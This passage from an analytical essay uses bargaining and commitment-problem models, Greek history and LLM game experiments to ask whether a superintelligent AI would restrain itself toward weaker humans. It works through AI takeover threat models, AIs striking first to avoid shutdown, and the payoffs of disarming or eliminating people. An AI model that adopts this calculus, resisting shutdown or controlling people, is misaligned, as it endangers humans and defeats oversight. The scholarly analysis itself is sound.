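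Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the danger comes from large and rapid shifts of power. In his model, war destroys a fraction d of everything, and the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. A very patient declining side attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy 10% of everything, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy a third, the fall must be more than 50 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough.

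A power reversal is about the largest possible shift in power, so the more a ruler has to fear from its subordinates, the less reason it has to believe their promises. Fearon notes that a rising side may avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. But if a subordinate gives away so much that the ruler has nothing to fear from it, the ruler can safely exploit it.

### Removing the rival

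Now suppose the promise could be trusted after all. In the model of alternating power, the ruler could either take from its subordinate or leave it alone. Give it a third option, which is to eliminate the subordinate. This costs *k* once and yields *g* in every period afterwards, but the ruler loses any trade with the subordinate, worth *b* per period. Elimination beats restraint if

**(g − b)/(1 − δ) > k**

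This condition does not depend on s, the chance of a swap. A swap changes nothing under restraint, because both parties keep the bargain, and after elimination there is nobody left to swap with. If g is 1, b is 0 and δ is 0.95, elimination is the better choice unless carrying it out takes more than 20 off the agent's payoff.

The table compares the ruler's options when there is no trade and the ruler loses 2 in each period of subjection. Exploitation here means taking while in power and suffering the same treatment after a swap.

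| Chance of a swap per period | Exploit | Show restraint | Eliminate, at a cost of 5 | Eliminate, at a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.9 | 0 | 15 | −5 |
| 1% | 11.7 | 0 | 15 | −5 |
| 10% | −3.8 | 0 | 15 | −5 |

If elimination subtracts 25 from the ruler's payoff, an insecure ruler switches from exploitation to restraint, as the argument predicts. If it subtracts only 5, the insecure ruler switches from exploitation to elimination. Fear of reversal deters exploitation in both cases, but it does not deter elimination.

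These figures overstate the value of restraint, because they assume that the former subordinate will keep the bargain when it rules. If elimination would benefit the present ruler, it would also benefit a successor in the same position, so the ruler should expect to be eliminated if it loses power. Even if it expected only ordinary exploitation, a 10% chance of a swap would make restraint worth −15.8. Elimination would then be better at any cost up to about 36, so the fear of reversal would give the ruler a reason to attack.

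Disarming the subordinate may serve the ruler nearly as well. If disarmament cuts the chance of a swap from 10% to 0.1%, exploitation becomes worth 18.9. Disarming and then exploiting therefore beats restraint if disarming lowers the ruler's payoff by less than 18.9.

Confinement, however, costs something in every period. Guards that cost 0.5 per period cost 10 over the whole future, twice as much as elimination at a cost of 5. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war that needs no shift in power. A state may attack because deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to destroy it. He quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and wondered whether its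 duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best moment, though it never did so.

### What could make elimination a bad bargain

An attempt at elimination may fail. Suppose failure leaves the ruler in permanent subjection, losing 2 per period, or 40 in total. If the attempt itself reduces the ruler's payoff by 5, it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%. The risk of failure is a serious deterrent between rivals of similar strength, but a weak one for a dominant enforcer, whose subordinates by definition cannot resist effectively.

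Third parties may also punish elimination. In the example with a cost of 5, the ruler gains 15 by eliminating the weaker agent. If the ruler has other possessions worth 1,000 and a punisher would take everything, a chance of punishment of about 1.5% is enough to make elimination a mistake. This is the best argument against attack when an agent already owns a great deal and would gain little from its victims. However, it depends on premise 2 again, since someone stronger must care about the victims and learn what happened to them.

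The weak may also be worth more alive. If trade with them brings in at least as much (b) as taking their resources would (g), the powerful agent never gains by eliminating them, however easy that would be. But an owner who keeps slaves alive for their value can still treat them terribly. This argument gives the powerful agent a reason to keep the weak alive, but a reason to treat them well only if good treatment makes them more valuable.

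### Melos and Athens

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island whose people were descended from Spartan colonists and wanted to stay neutral. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue in book 5 of his history, though it is uncertain how much of it anyone really said. His Melians make the self-interested argument almost in full. They say it is in Athens' own interest to let people in danger appeal to what is fair, because if Athens ever fell, others would take a terrible vengeance on it and make it an example to the world.

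The Athenians answer that the end of their empire does not frighten them. They say a ruling power like Sparta is less dangerous to those it defeats than subjects who rise up and overpower their masters. They want Melos because they fear their subjects, who would conclude that Athens was afraid to attack a weak island if it left one independent. Conquering Melos, they argue, will therefore make the empire safer as well as larger.

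In terms of the basic inequality, the Athenians accepted that p was above zero, but they thought their treatment of Melos would make little difference to how Sparta treated them, and that restraint would raise the chance of a revolt. They offered to let the Melians keep their land if they became allies and paid tribute. The Melians refused, and surrendered that winter after a siege. The Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to take over the island.

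Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet in 405 BC. In book 2 of the *Hellenica*, Xenophon writes that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and several other peoples. By the time the starving city surrendered in 404 BC, Corinth, Thebes and other allies of Sparta were urging that it be destroyed.

The Spartans refused. According to Xenophon, they said they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service when Greece was in its greatest danger, the Persian invasions some 75 years earlier. They made Athens pull down its long walls and the fortifications of its port, give up all but twelve of its ships and follow Sparta in war. Many historians suspect that Sparta also wanted to keep Athens as a counterweight to Thebes.

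On either explanation, Athens's treatment of Melos did not determine how Sparta treated Athens. Sparta spared Athens despite its bad record, so a better record could hardly have gained it much more. The Melians had correctly foreseen that Athens would fall and that its people would be afraid, but the Athenians had judged Sparta more accurately.

Still, premise 2 was partly true. The allies who wanted Athens destroyed might have prevailed. Xenophon also reports that after the sea battle the victors executed their Athenian prisoners, because the Athenians had thrown the crews of two captured ships overboard and had voted, if they won, to cut off the right hand of every man they captured. The victors spared the general Adeimantus, who had opposed that decree, although some accused him of betraying the fleet. Athens's treatment of captives thus affected the fate of these prisoners, although Sparta's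 memory of an old alliance, or its present interests, mattered more to the fate of the city.

### Rulers who expect to be punished

The political scientist Hein Goemans found that rulers who expect prison or death after losing office are, if anything, less cautious than others, which is evidence against the idea that fear of a large loss makes rulers gentle. *War and Punishment* (2000) compares what happened to leaders after wars under different kinds of government. Democratic leaders who lost a war often lost office but rarely suffered anything worse, and harsh dictators could often survive a small defeat. Leaders of regimes in between, which repress some of their opponents but not enough to be safe from them, were likely to face exile, prison or death whether they lost badly or only slightly.

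For such a leader, a moderately bad peace is as dangerous as a disaster, so it makes sense to fight on for the victory that might save him. Suppose he counts punishment as a loss of 10, and accepting defeat now makes it certain. Fighting on with a 20% chance of winning lowers his expected loss to 8, however many other people die. Goemans used this to explain why Germany's leaders in the First World War raised their war aims as their prospects got worse.

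In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans extended the idea to the start of conflicts. They found that leaders were more likely to start a conflict when they were at greater risk of removal by force, and less likely when they were at greater risk of losing office in the ordinary way. This is only indirect evidence about how rulers treat their subordinates, because these leaders were fighting other states. But it suggests that a larger L can make a ruler more dangerous if acting moderately would not make losing power any less bad for the ruler. Independent courts that leave former leaders unpunished may therefore help keep current leaders peaceful.

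### War between humans and AI

Humans now stand to lose power to AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the work of Fearon and Powell to AI systems with broadly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. He expects their chance of winning a conflict to rise as developers spend more on data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and faster still once AIs improve other AIs. When power shifts this much and this quickly, promises can't be trusted. People who expect such a shift have a reason to shut the systems down while they can, and AIs that expect a shutdown have a reason to strike first.

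Some obvious compromises would make things worse because they themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and has less to bargain with the next time humans want something. If humans instead grant AIs a limited right to improve themselves, the AIs become stronger and can demand more.

Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. Human enemies often spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. This kind of reciprocity requires each side to be able to respond in kind, but AIs may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return.

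His proposals include better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, a place for them in democratic institutions, and a territory of their own (he suggests Antarctica). The limits on growth address the commitment problem most directly, because they keep the shift in power small enough for a bargain to hold. But they would also require AIs, or their developers, to give up what they want most.

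Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. He says models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less and less from conflict as the gap in power grows. This makes k approach zero in the elimination condition. The stronger side then benefits from elimination whenever the weaker side's resources are worth more than trade with it.

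*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simpler game. Humans choose whether to trust an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or try to shut it down first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium if the AGI would do worse by fighting than by cooperating. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is for humans to try to shut the AGI down and for the AGI to fight them.

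States competing to build such systems face the same problem with each other. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has a superintelligence. A state that falls behind would have to rely on the winner's promises, so it might prefer to fight while it still can.

A superintelligence that had already won would have little to fear from human armies. But people could build another superintelligence, which might be a serious rival. The first AI could remove that danger by taking away their advanced computers, which would not require killing anyone, or by killing everyone. A selfish AI would weigh the lasting burden of keeping watch against the burden of elimination, as Eisenhower did. If watching people took almost no resources and killing them were risky, it would disarm them and leave them alive.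 Fear of a rival therefore gives an AI a reason to control people, though not necessarily to kill them, and it gives the AI no reason to treat them well.

### Making peace worth more than victory

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs before that point. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and moderately powerful AIs under current law, which treats AI systems as property that their owners may delete or retrain.

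| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening AIs with legal penalties does not deter them, because they already expect to be deleted and have nothing more to lose.

Salib and Goldstein think that protecting AIs from the worst treatment, such as by giving them a right not to be deleted, would probably fail to prevent conflict. The rights would burden humans, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw them later, particularly if humans feared that AIs were about to overtake them. Any peace would also be fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give AIs more than 1,000 before obeying was better for the AIs than attacking. That would leave humans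 with less than 2,999, when they could get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone.

Instead, they would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it. Ordinary contracts, such as one trading a vaccine for computing time, are small enough to enforce, and both sides gain from each one. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

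The calculation leaves out discounting. According to a footnote, including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. But at a discount factor of 0.95 per exchange, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 60. Trade beats a gain of 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994. This is less demanding than it looks if exchanges are frequent, since with one exchange a day it amounts to a yearly factor of about 0.80. So the plan could work between parties that trade often and are fairly patient, but no amount of trade will deter an impatient party from attacking.

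Trade also does not remove the danger that fear will lead to war. Even when peace is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, either will attack if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If peace is worth 20,000, that threshold rises to about 94%. More trade therefore makes peace more robust, but the sides still need some trust in each other.

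Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces human conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in another of their examples, the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent even though this badly damaged the country's trade. The Inquisition kept what it confiscated, while others bore most of the losses. An AI that could take human property for itself might similarly care little about what other AIs lost in trade.

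Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume, because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that a party that is better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to others. An AI whose time is extremely valuable may pay people to do work it could do better itself.

However, comparative advantage shows only that an AI gains something from trading with people. Peace also depends on how that gain compares with what the AI could get by taking their resources. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 a year to an AI, but the land and energy that support that person would be worth 50. Trade is profitable, but eliminating the person is more profitable by 40 a year, so only what the AI would lose by attacking gives it a reason not to. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people end up with nothing to offer, AIs will again do best by seizing what they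 own, and that the most powerful AIs might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which also favours cooperation with AIs, acknowledges that humans will be unable to enforce an equilibrium once AGI surpasses them. *Against Coercion* (2026) addresses the same problem. It would give AIs permanent ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources they need to exist, and it asks why a superintelligence with these rights would stay loyal. Part of its answer is that AIs will want the legal order to protect them from each other, as Hanson and Assadi also argue. It therefore faces the same objection, that AIs could leave humans out of that order.

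## What the powerful agent would have to be like

A superintelligence could have good reason to fear a future superior and still not act on that reason. The argument's fifth premise, that the agent acts on such reasons, combines several assumptions about its psychology. The agent has to care what happens to itself or its goals after a power reversal, and look far enough ahead for the reversal to matter. It has to take small risks of large losses seriously and keep doubting its own supremacy. It also has to change its behavior now because of an abstract argument about a superior it has never met.

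### Something to lose

Suppose an agent only wants to finish a task by the end of the week, and there is a 1% chance per year that a more powerful agent will arrive, or about 0.02% this week. Even if the more powerful agent would take everything, and restraint were certain to prevent this, restraint would save only about 0.02% of the agent's resources in expectation. If restraint means giving up 1% of its resources, the agent gives up about fifty times what it can expect to save.

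An agent with a very long-term goal may also lose little from defeat if its successor would serve the same goal. A paperclip maker that expects its conqueror to use 90% of what it seizes to make paperclips would lose only 10% of what it values if defeated. If restraint meant giving up 1% of what it values, the chance of reversal would have to be at least 10% for restraint to be worthwhile, instead of the 1% needed if defeat meant losing everything. If the conqueror would make more paperclips than the first machine could, the first machine should prefer to be defeated. An AI that expects its developer to replace it with a better version that has the same goals could be in this position.

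Most agents would still have some reason to survive. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that a surviving agent could choose to do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. Survival therefore adds options without removing any, so an agent with almost any goal should at least not mind surviving. But the extra options are valuable only if the agent can use them to achieve its goal better than the world would without it. A paperclip maker gains nothing from them if its successor would be equally good at making paperclips.

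### Attitude to risk

Two agents can agree on all the facts and still disagree about restraint. Suppose restraint takes up 1% of an agent's resources and guarantees the agent good treatment by any superior. An agent that exploits its subordinates keeps that 1%, but has a 0.7% chance of meeting a superior that takes everything.

An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount expects to keep 99.3% if it exploits and 99% if it shows restraint, so it exploits. An agent that values resources by their square root cares less about each extra unit than the last. It shows restraint, because restraint gives it an expected utility of about 0.995 (the square root of 0.99), compared with 0.993 for exploiting.

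The table shows how likely the loss must be before restraint pays, for agents that value resources in different ways.

| How the agent values its resources | Chance of losing everything above which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| By their square (it likes risk) | 1.99% |
| In proportion to their amount | 1.00% |
| By their square root | 0.50% |
| By their tenth root | 0.10% |
| It is fully satisfied with half or more, and less is worthless to it | 0% |
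| It is satisfied with 99.5% or more, and less is worthless to it | No chance is high enough |

The square root only halves the threshold. The thresholds are even closer if the superior would take half of everything instead of all of it, at 2% for the proportional agent and 1.7% for the square-root agent. So moderate risk aversion changes the decision only in fairly close cases. Only the agents in the last two rows have attitudes that settle the decision almost regardless of the odds.

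Tarsney calls such agents "easy to please" and "hard to please", and shows that they choose differently between two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An easy-to-please agent that dislikes only one outcome will rule it out, which guarantees a good result, while the other option would leave a one-in-twelve chance of the bad one. A hard-to-please agent that likes only one outcome will make that outcome more likely, because this gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

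Restraint helps protect against the worst outcome, so it appeals to an agent that already has nearly everything it wants. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is never in that position. However, the caution that makes an agent willing to give something up for restraint also makes it willing to spend resources on weapons or to attack a possible rival first. It will choose restraint only if restraint protects it better.

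Some agents might treat very small chances as zero. That would protect them from the Pascalian threats discussed earlier, but it would also remove their reason for restraint whenever the risk of reversal was that small.

### What intelligence does not supply

A superintelligence would not necessarily be prudent. The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named, is that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends a similar separation between intelligence and wisdom, on which an intelligent system accepts a goal and pursues it efficiently, but needs wisdom to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

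The same reasoning applies to patience and caution, which are partly matters of what an agent wants. An agent that doesn't care about anything after Friday has made no factual mistake, so becoming more intelligent won't necessarily make it care. Intelligence should help an agent estimate how likely it is to meet a more powerful one, and how much its conduct would matter if it did. But better estimates might show that it has less to fear than it thought.

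*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair description of animals, and training may likewise shape an AI's abilities and values together. The argument also gives some reason to expect intelligent agents to care about their own survival. But evolved intelligence can come with little concern for the weak, as human treatment of other animals shows. The objection also doesn't imply any particular degree of patience or attitude to risk.

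The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely developers are to produce each one. Tarsney uses it only to explain why some people worry about AI, and he doesn't defend it. He allows that future AIs may predictably have goals that make them uninterested in power, or that would make their power harmless.

Even if nobody knows an agent's goals, we can still ask what most goals would lead it to do. Tarsney models an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events, and whose goals are drawn at random without favouring any outcome in advance. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers every gamble the other offers and at least one more. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. If the additional options improve its prospects for almost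 any goal, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful position, and would even accept a small risk to reach it.

Real choices are seldom this simple, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. In the example with ten outcomes, nobody can say which of the two kinds of power a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict such choices.

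Gallow accepted that some goals are useful for almost any purpose but doubted that power is one of them, and Thorstad argued that earlier mathematical results did not strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney's reply is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in his model would be tempted to seek such power, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. He thinks the theory would predict much less in a world where many powerful agents hold each other in check.

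A dominant enforcer is close to having such power, so it probably has a lot to lose from a reversal, which supports the argument for restraint. But the same desire for power can make it want to weaken others. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power at least partly limits another's. Tarsney gives an exception in which friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody loses by it.

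### A ruler with a long view

Patience can give a selfish agent a reason for restraint even if it has nobody to fear. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the superintelligence can buy it or steal it.

If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, their threat is credible and the machine buys rather than steals. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

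A machine too strong to punish may still take only a moderate share if equally strong machines control the neighbouring areas, because people will move some of their production to a rival's area if it steals everything. Even if people have nowhere to go, the machine has a reason not to take everything, because people who have lost it all will produce less afterwards. It may do better by taxing them and leaving them enough to make further work worthwhile.

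In both cases, the machine takes the moderate share if

**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

where S is what it gets by taking everything now, s is what it can then get in each later period, and T is what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. Suppose S is 100, s is 5 and T is 20. The machine then taxes if its discount factor δ is at least about 0.84. At 0.95, taxing is worth 400 to it and stealing only 195.

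In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the machine wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if the delayed zinc is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people. If zinc is worth 20 on delivery and ignoring people is worth 12, the machine pays as long as the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40%.

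Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no way to leave, and the superintelligence is myopic.

In this model, rival machines protect people by giving them somewhere else to go. Even a ruler certain that no rival would ever conquer or judge it would still have a reason to tax people moderately. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a superior caring about the ruler's record, but it works only if people keep producing something the ruler wants.

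Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and most of its existence lies in the future. But an agent with a long life ahead of it may still not care much about future benefits. Some researchers have proposed giving AIs short-term preferences to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire by making theft more attractive. Both may be right, since a short-sighted AI may be less likely to become dominant but more dangerous if it does.

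Patience also stops protecting people if the machine can replace them. If the machine in the example can also spend 100 once to replace people with equipment that yields 30 in every period, starting now, its choice depends on its discount factor. It steals if the factor is below about 0.84, taxes if the factor is between 0.84 and 0.90, and replaces people if it is more patient than that.

Thompson answers that even if the machine could produce zinc better than people can, it would have more valuable things to do with its time. Like Salib and Goldstein's proposal, this argument relies on comparative advantage. Both are limited because people's land and energy may be worth more to a machine than their work.

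### Doubting one's own supremacy

Unlike Thompson's ruler, an agent that restrains itself for fear of a superior must keep believing that one might appear. Its own success tends to weaken that belief. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the estimated chance of losing the next contest after *n* wins and no losses is 1 in *n* + 2. After 98 wins the chance is 1%, and after 998 wins it is 0.1%.

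The number of contests still to come matters too. By the same rule, an agent with 98 wins that expects another hundred contests has about a 50% chance of losing at least one of them. A long record of victories should therefore reassure a short-sighted agent much more than a far-sighted one. (The rule treats all opponents as similar, so it would be a poor guide if the next one came from a much older civilization.)

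The agent must also consider how its conduct would look to a superior, and some psychologists have suggested that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's position. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) reported four experiments and a correlational study. In one experiment, people drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Those primed to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. In two others, people primed with power were less likely to take into account that someone else lacked information they themselves had.

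These results have not held up well. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton et al., 2016) repeated an experiment on privileged information with 2,969 people from twenty universities and an online sample. The original difference between the groups was 0.77 standard deviations. In the repetition, it was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10, so any effect of this procedure is probably tiny.

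Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the letter E experiment. An online American sample leaned in the predicted direction, but a British one and a group tested in person did not. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which is compatible with an effect in either direction or none.

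Feeling powerful for a few minutes in an experiment is also very different from ruling people for years. *The vertical dimension of social relations and accurate interpersonal perception* (2015), a meta-analysis, reports little consensus on how power, dominance and status relate to accuracy in reading other people. In studies that used a standard test, people of higher socioeconomic status were more accurate. The human evidence therefore gives no good reason to think that power by itself prevents rulers from understanding how others see them.

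A ruler could understand others without treating them better. *Acceleration with steering* describes experiments that tested whether powerful people would consider others' interests when sharing information if they also took others' perspectives or were held accountable. A dominant enforcer can take another's perspective whenever it likes, but only someone stronger can hold it accountable.

### Knowing a reason and acting on it

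An agent can understand a good argument for restraint and still fail to follow it. Researchers have put language models in games with unequal power, and one study compared what the models could work out with what they did. The studies used particular models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, playing for imaginary stakes, so the results don't show how a superintelligence would behave.

In the dictator game, a selfish dictator has no reason to give anything. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues ran the game with eight models in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), using ten neutral wordings of the request and repeating each ten times per model in every setting. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When the models didn't split it equally, they more often gave away more than half than less, though a small Qwen model was more selfish than the rest.

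This generosity can't be prudence, because the game offers no reward for it. In some models, it also changed with the wording of the prompt. DeepSeek's general chatbot instructions made several models noticeably more generous, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the researchers wrote "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin". Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may split equally because that seems like the safe or normal answer.

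Models can look much less generous when they have to bargain. In the multi-round ultimatum game in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a payoff of 83.35 as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. The weaker model could have refused its offers, so Gemini's advantage came from negotiating better.

In one game, the powerful player, called the king, has a selfish reason for restraint. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted the game from an experiment with human players by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Three of them, the peasants, can each take up to $30 per round. The king then sees what they took and can take any amount of the rest. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. In each round, a player earns one point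 for every $3 it takes, plus one for every $4 left in the pool after all four have taken.

Suppose each peasant takes $15, leaving $75. A king that takes all $75 scores 25 and ends the game. A king that takes only $15 scores 20 and leaves $60, which doubles to $120, so it can repeat this every round and score 240 over twelve rounds. The king never becomes a peasant, so the game tests whether a model acts on a long-term stake, as in Thompson's model, and not whether it responds to the risk of a reversal.

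Most of the eleven models did badly. The share of games that lasted twelve rounds was on average 72.7% lower with a king than in a version where all four players had equal power, and 87.3% lower if the king could also misreport the size of the pool. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash sustained the pool in every game with an ordinary king, but GPT-4o-mini usually destroyed it in the first round. Borah ran only five games per model in each version, so the figures for single models are rough.

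The word "king" does not seem to explain the results. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D", GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool in about one round and GPT-4o still preserved it. The human kings played a single round, so they had no later rounds to protect, and they took $18.16 on average. In the first of their twelve rounds, GPT-4o took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60.

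Many of the models that failed understood the problem. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount to take in all fifty questions. Six models also had to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that would earn more over several rounds. Each chose correctly at least 92% of the time, but four of them never kept the pool going for twelve rounds with an ordinary king.

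GPT-4o did act on the long-term reason, though human annotators judged that 90% of a small sample of its reasoning in the role of king showed concern for everyone's welfare. In games that lasted to the end, it took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when there were no later rounds to protect.

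## How much good treatment the argument would secure

An agent that is patient, cautious and unsure of its supremacy still has to decide how well to treat weaker agents. Sparing humanity could mean storing a file about people or leaving them free to run their own affairs. A selfish agent will spend resources on the better treatment only if the stronger agent it fears cares about the difference.

### From a stored record to self-government

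In the weakest case, only a record of humanity might survive. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI might preserve human brains, or a digital description of them, as a relic of its own history. Aliens might later buy a copy and run digital humans for their own purposes. The page calls this the most plausible story in which humanity lives on after such an AI, though not a happy one. An AI that expects such buyers has a reason to keep good records but not to keep people alive.

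A somewhat better outcome would be a few survivors in a shelter. The next steps up are bare subsistence for everyone, comfort without freedom, and flourishing with self-government. An AI that kept everyone alive in shelters would still not have shown restraint, because it would have taken their planet.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping them physically alive would probably take less than a billionth, even if the Earth's environment were also preserved. Most of these resources would be lost through delay. Using Toby Ord's estimate of the resources lost per year of delay, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days and a billionth to about five years.

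These figures apply to an AI that has already won. If killing people would raise its chance of taking over by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up about 1% of everything it hopes to gain, ten million times what it would give up by sparing them after it had won. The *Notes* therefore doubt that a very small motive to spare people would protect them during the takeover. They offer a rough guess that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

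An AI also needs a reason to treat people well, even if doing so would take very little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than half a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he does not give away $77 for purposes that don't interest him. One reader of the *Notes* added that a billionth of everything may still be an entire galaxy. These points are a serious objection to relying on an AI's slight fondness for people. They matter less if the AI treats people well to insure itself, because it could lose a billion times as many galaxies as it gives up.

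The basic inequality also applies to each improvement in treatment. A selfish agent will move from one level to a better one only if

**extra cost < p × extra Δ × L**

If the superior agent spares any AI whose makers are still alive, an AI can meet that condition by keeping a hundred people in a shelter just as well as by leaving humanity free on its planet. The extra Δ from leaving the planet free is zero, so the AI will choose the shelter even if it would have to give up almost nothing more to leave the planet free.

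Uncertainty about the superior's standard can help people here. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of meeting a superior that could take everything, and 1% of such superiors insist that weaker beings have good lives. Good lives are then worth up to 0.1% of its resources to the AI, a million times the estimated cost of preserving the Earth. (This assumes that no superior would punish the AI for being generous.)

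Freedom may be harder to secure than comfort, because free people could build a rival superintelligence. If they have a one in a million chance of building one that takes everything, leaving them free gives the AI an expected loss of a millionth of its resources, a thousand times what it gives up by leaving them their planet. The AI in the example would still accept that loss. But if the chance is above 0.1%, it will keep people comfortable without letting them be free.

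### Comfort without freedom

Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, compares humans under AI to his two dogs. The dogs have food, health care and time to play, and do no work, while their wolf ancestors hunted, formed packs and took risks. An AI that wanted to show a more powerful agent that the humans under it were healthy and contented might well prefer to give them a life like the dogs'.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be slavery even if the AI were kind. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A power that tracks people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they can effectively contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. For Sparrow, an AI that could harm people if it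 wanted to dominates them even if it never wants to.

On this view, nobody can be free under a dominant enforcer. The highest outcome on the scale would be people governing themselves with the enforcer's permission. If the enforcer feared a stronger agent, that permission might be more reliable, but people would then depend on the stronger agent too, and they would have no way to call on it for help.

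Someone who counts people as free when nobody actually interferes with them will find this too strict. A people whose ruler has left them alone for a thousand years still live differently from a people under daily supervision. But Sparrow's argument explains why even the first group might work hard to avoid displeasing the ruler.

### What kindness can signal

A superior might care how an AI treats people because that treatment reveals what kind of agent the AI is. Suppose there are two types, one patient and one short-sighted, and neither cares about people. The superior would work with the patient type but not with the short-sighted one, which would break agreements. The patient AI would give up as much as 2% of its resources to be trusted, but the short-sighted one would give up only 0.1%, because its meeting with the superior is far in the future.

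| Cost of treating people well | Patient AI | Short-sighted AI | What good treatment reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billionth | Pays | Pays | Nothing about which type it is |
| 1% | Pays | Refuses | The AI is patient |
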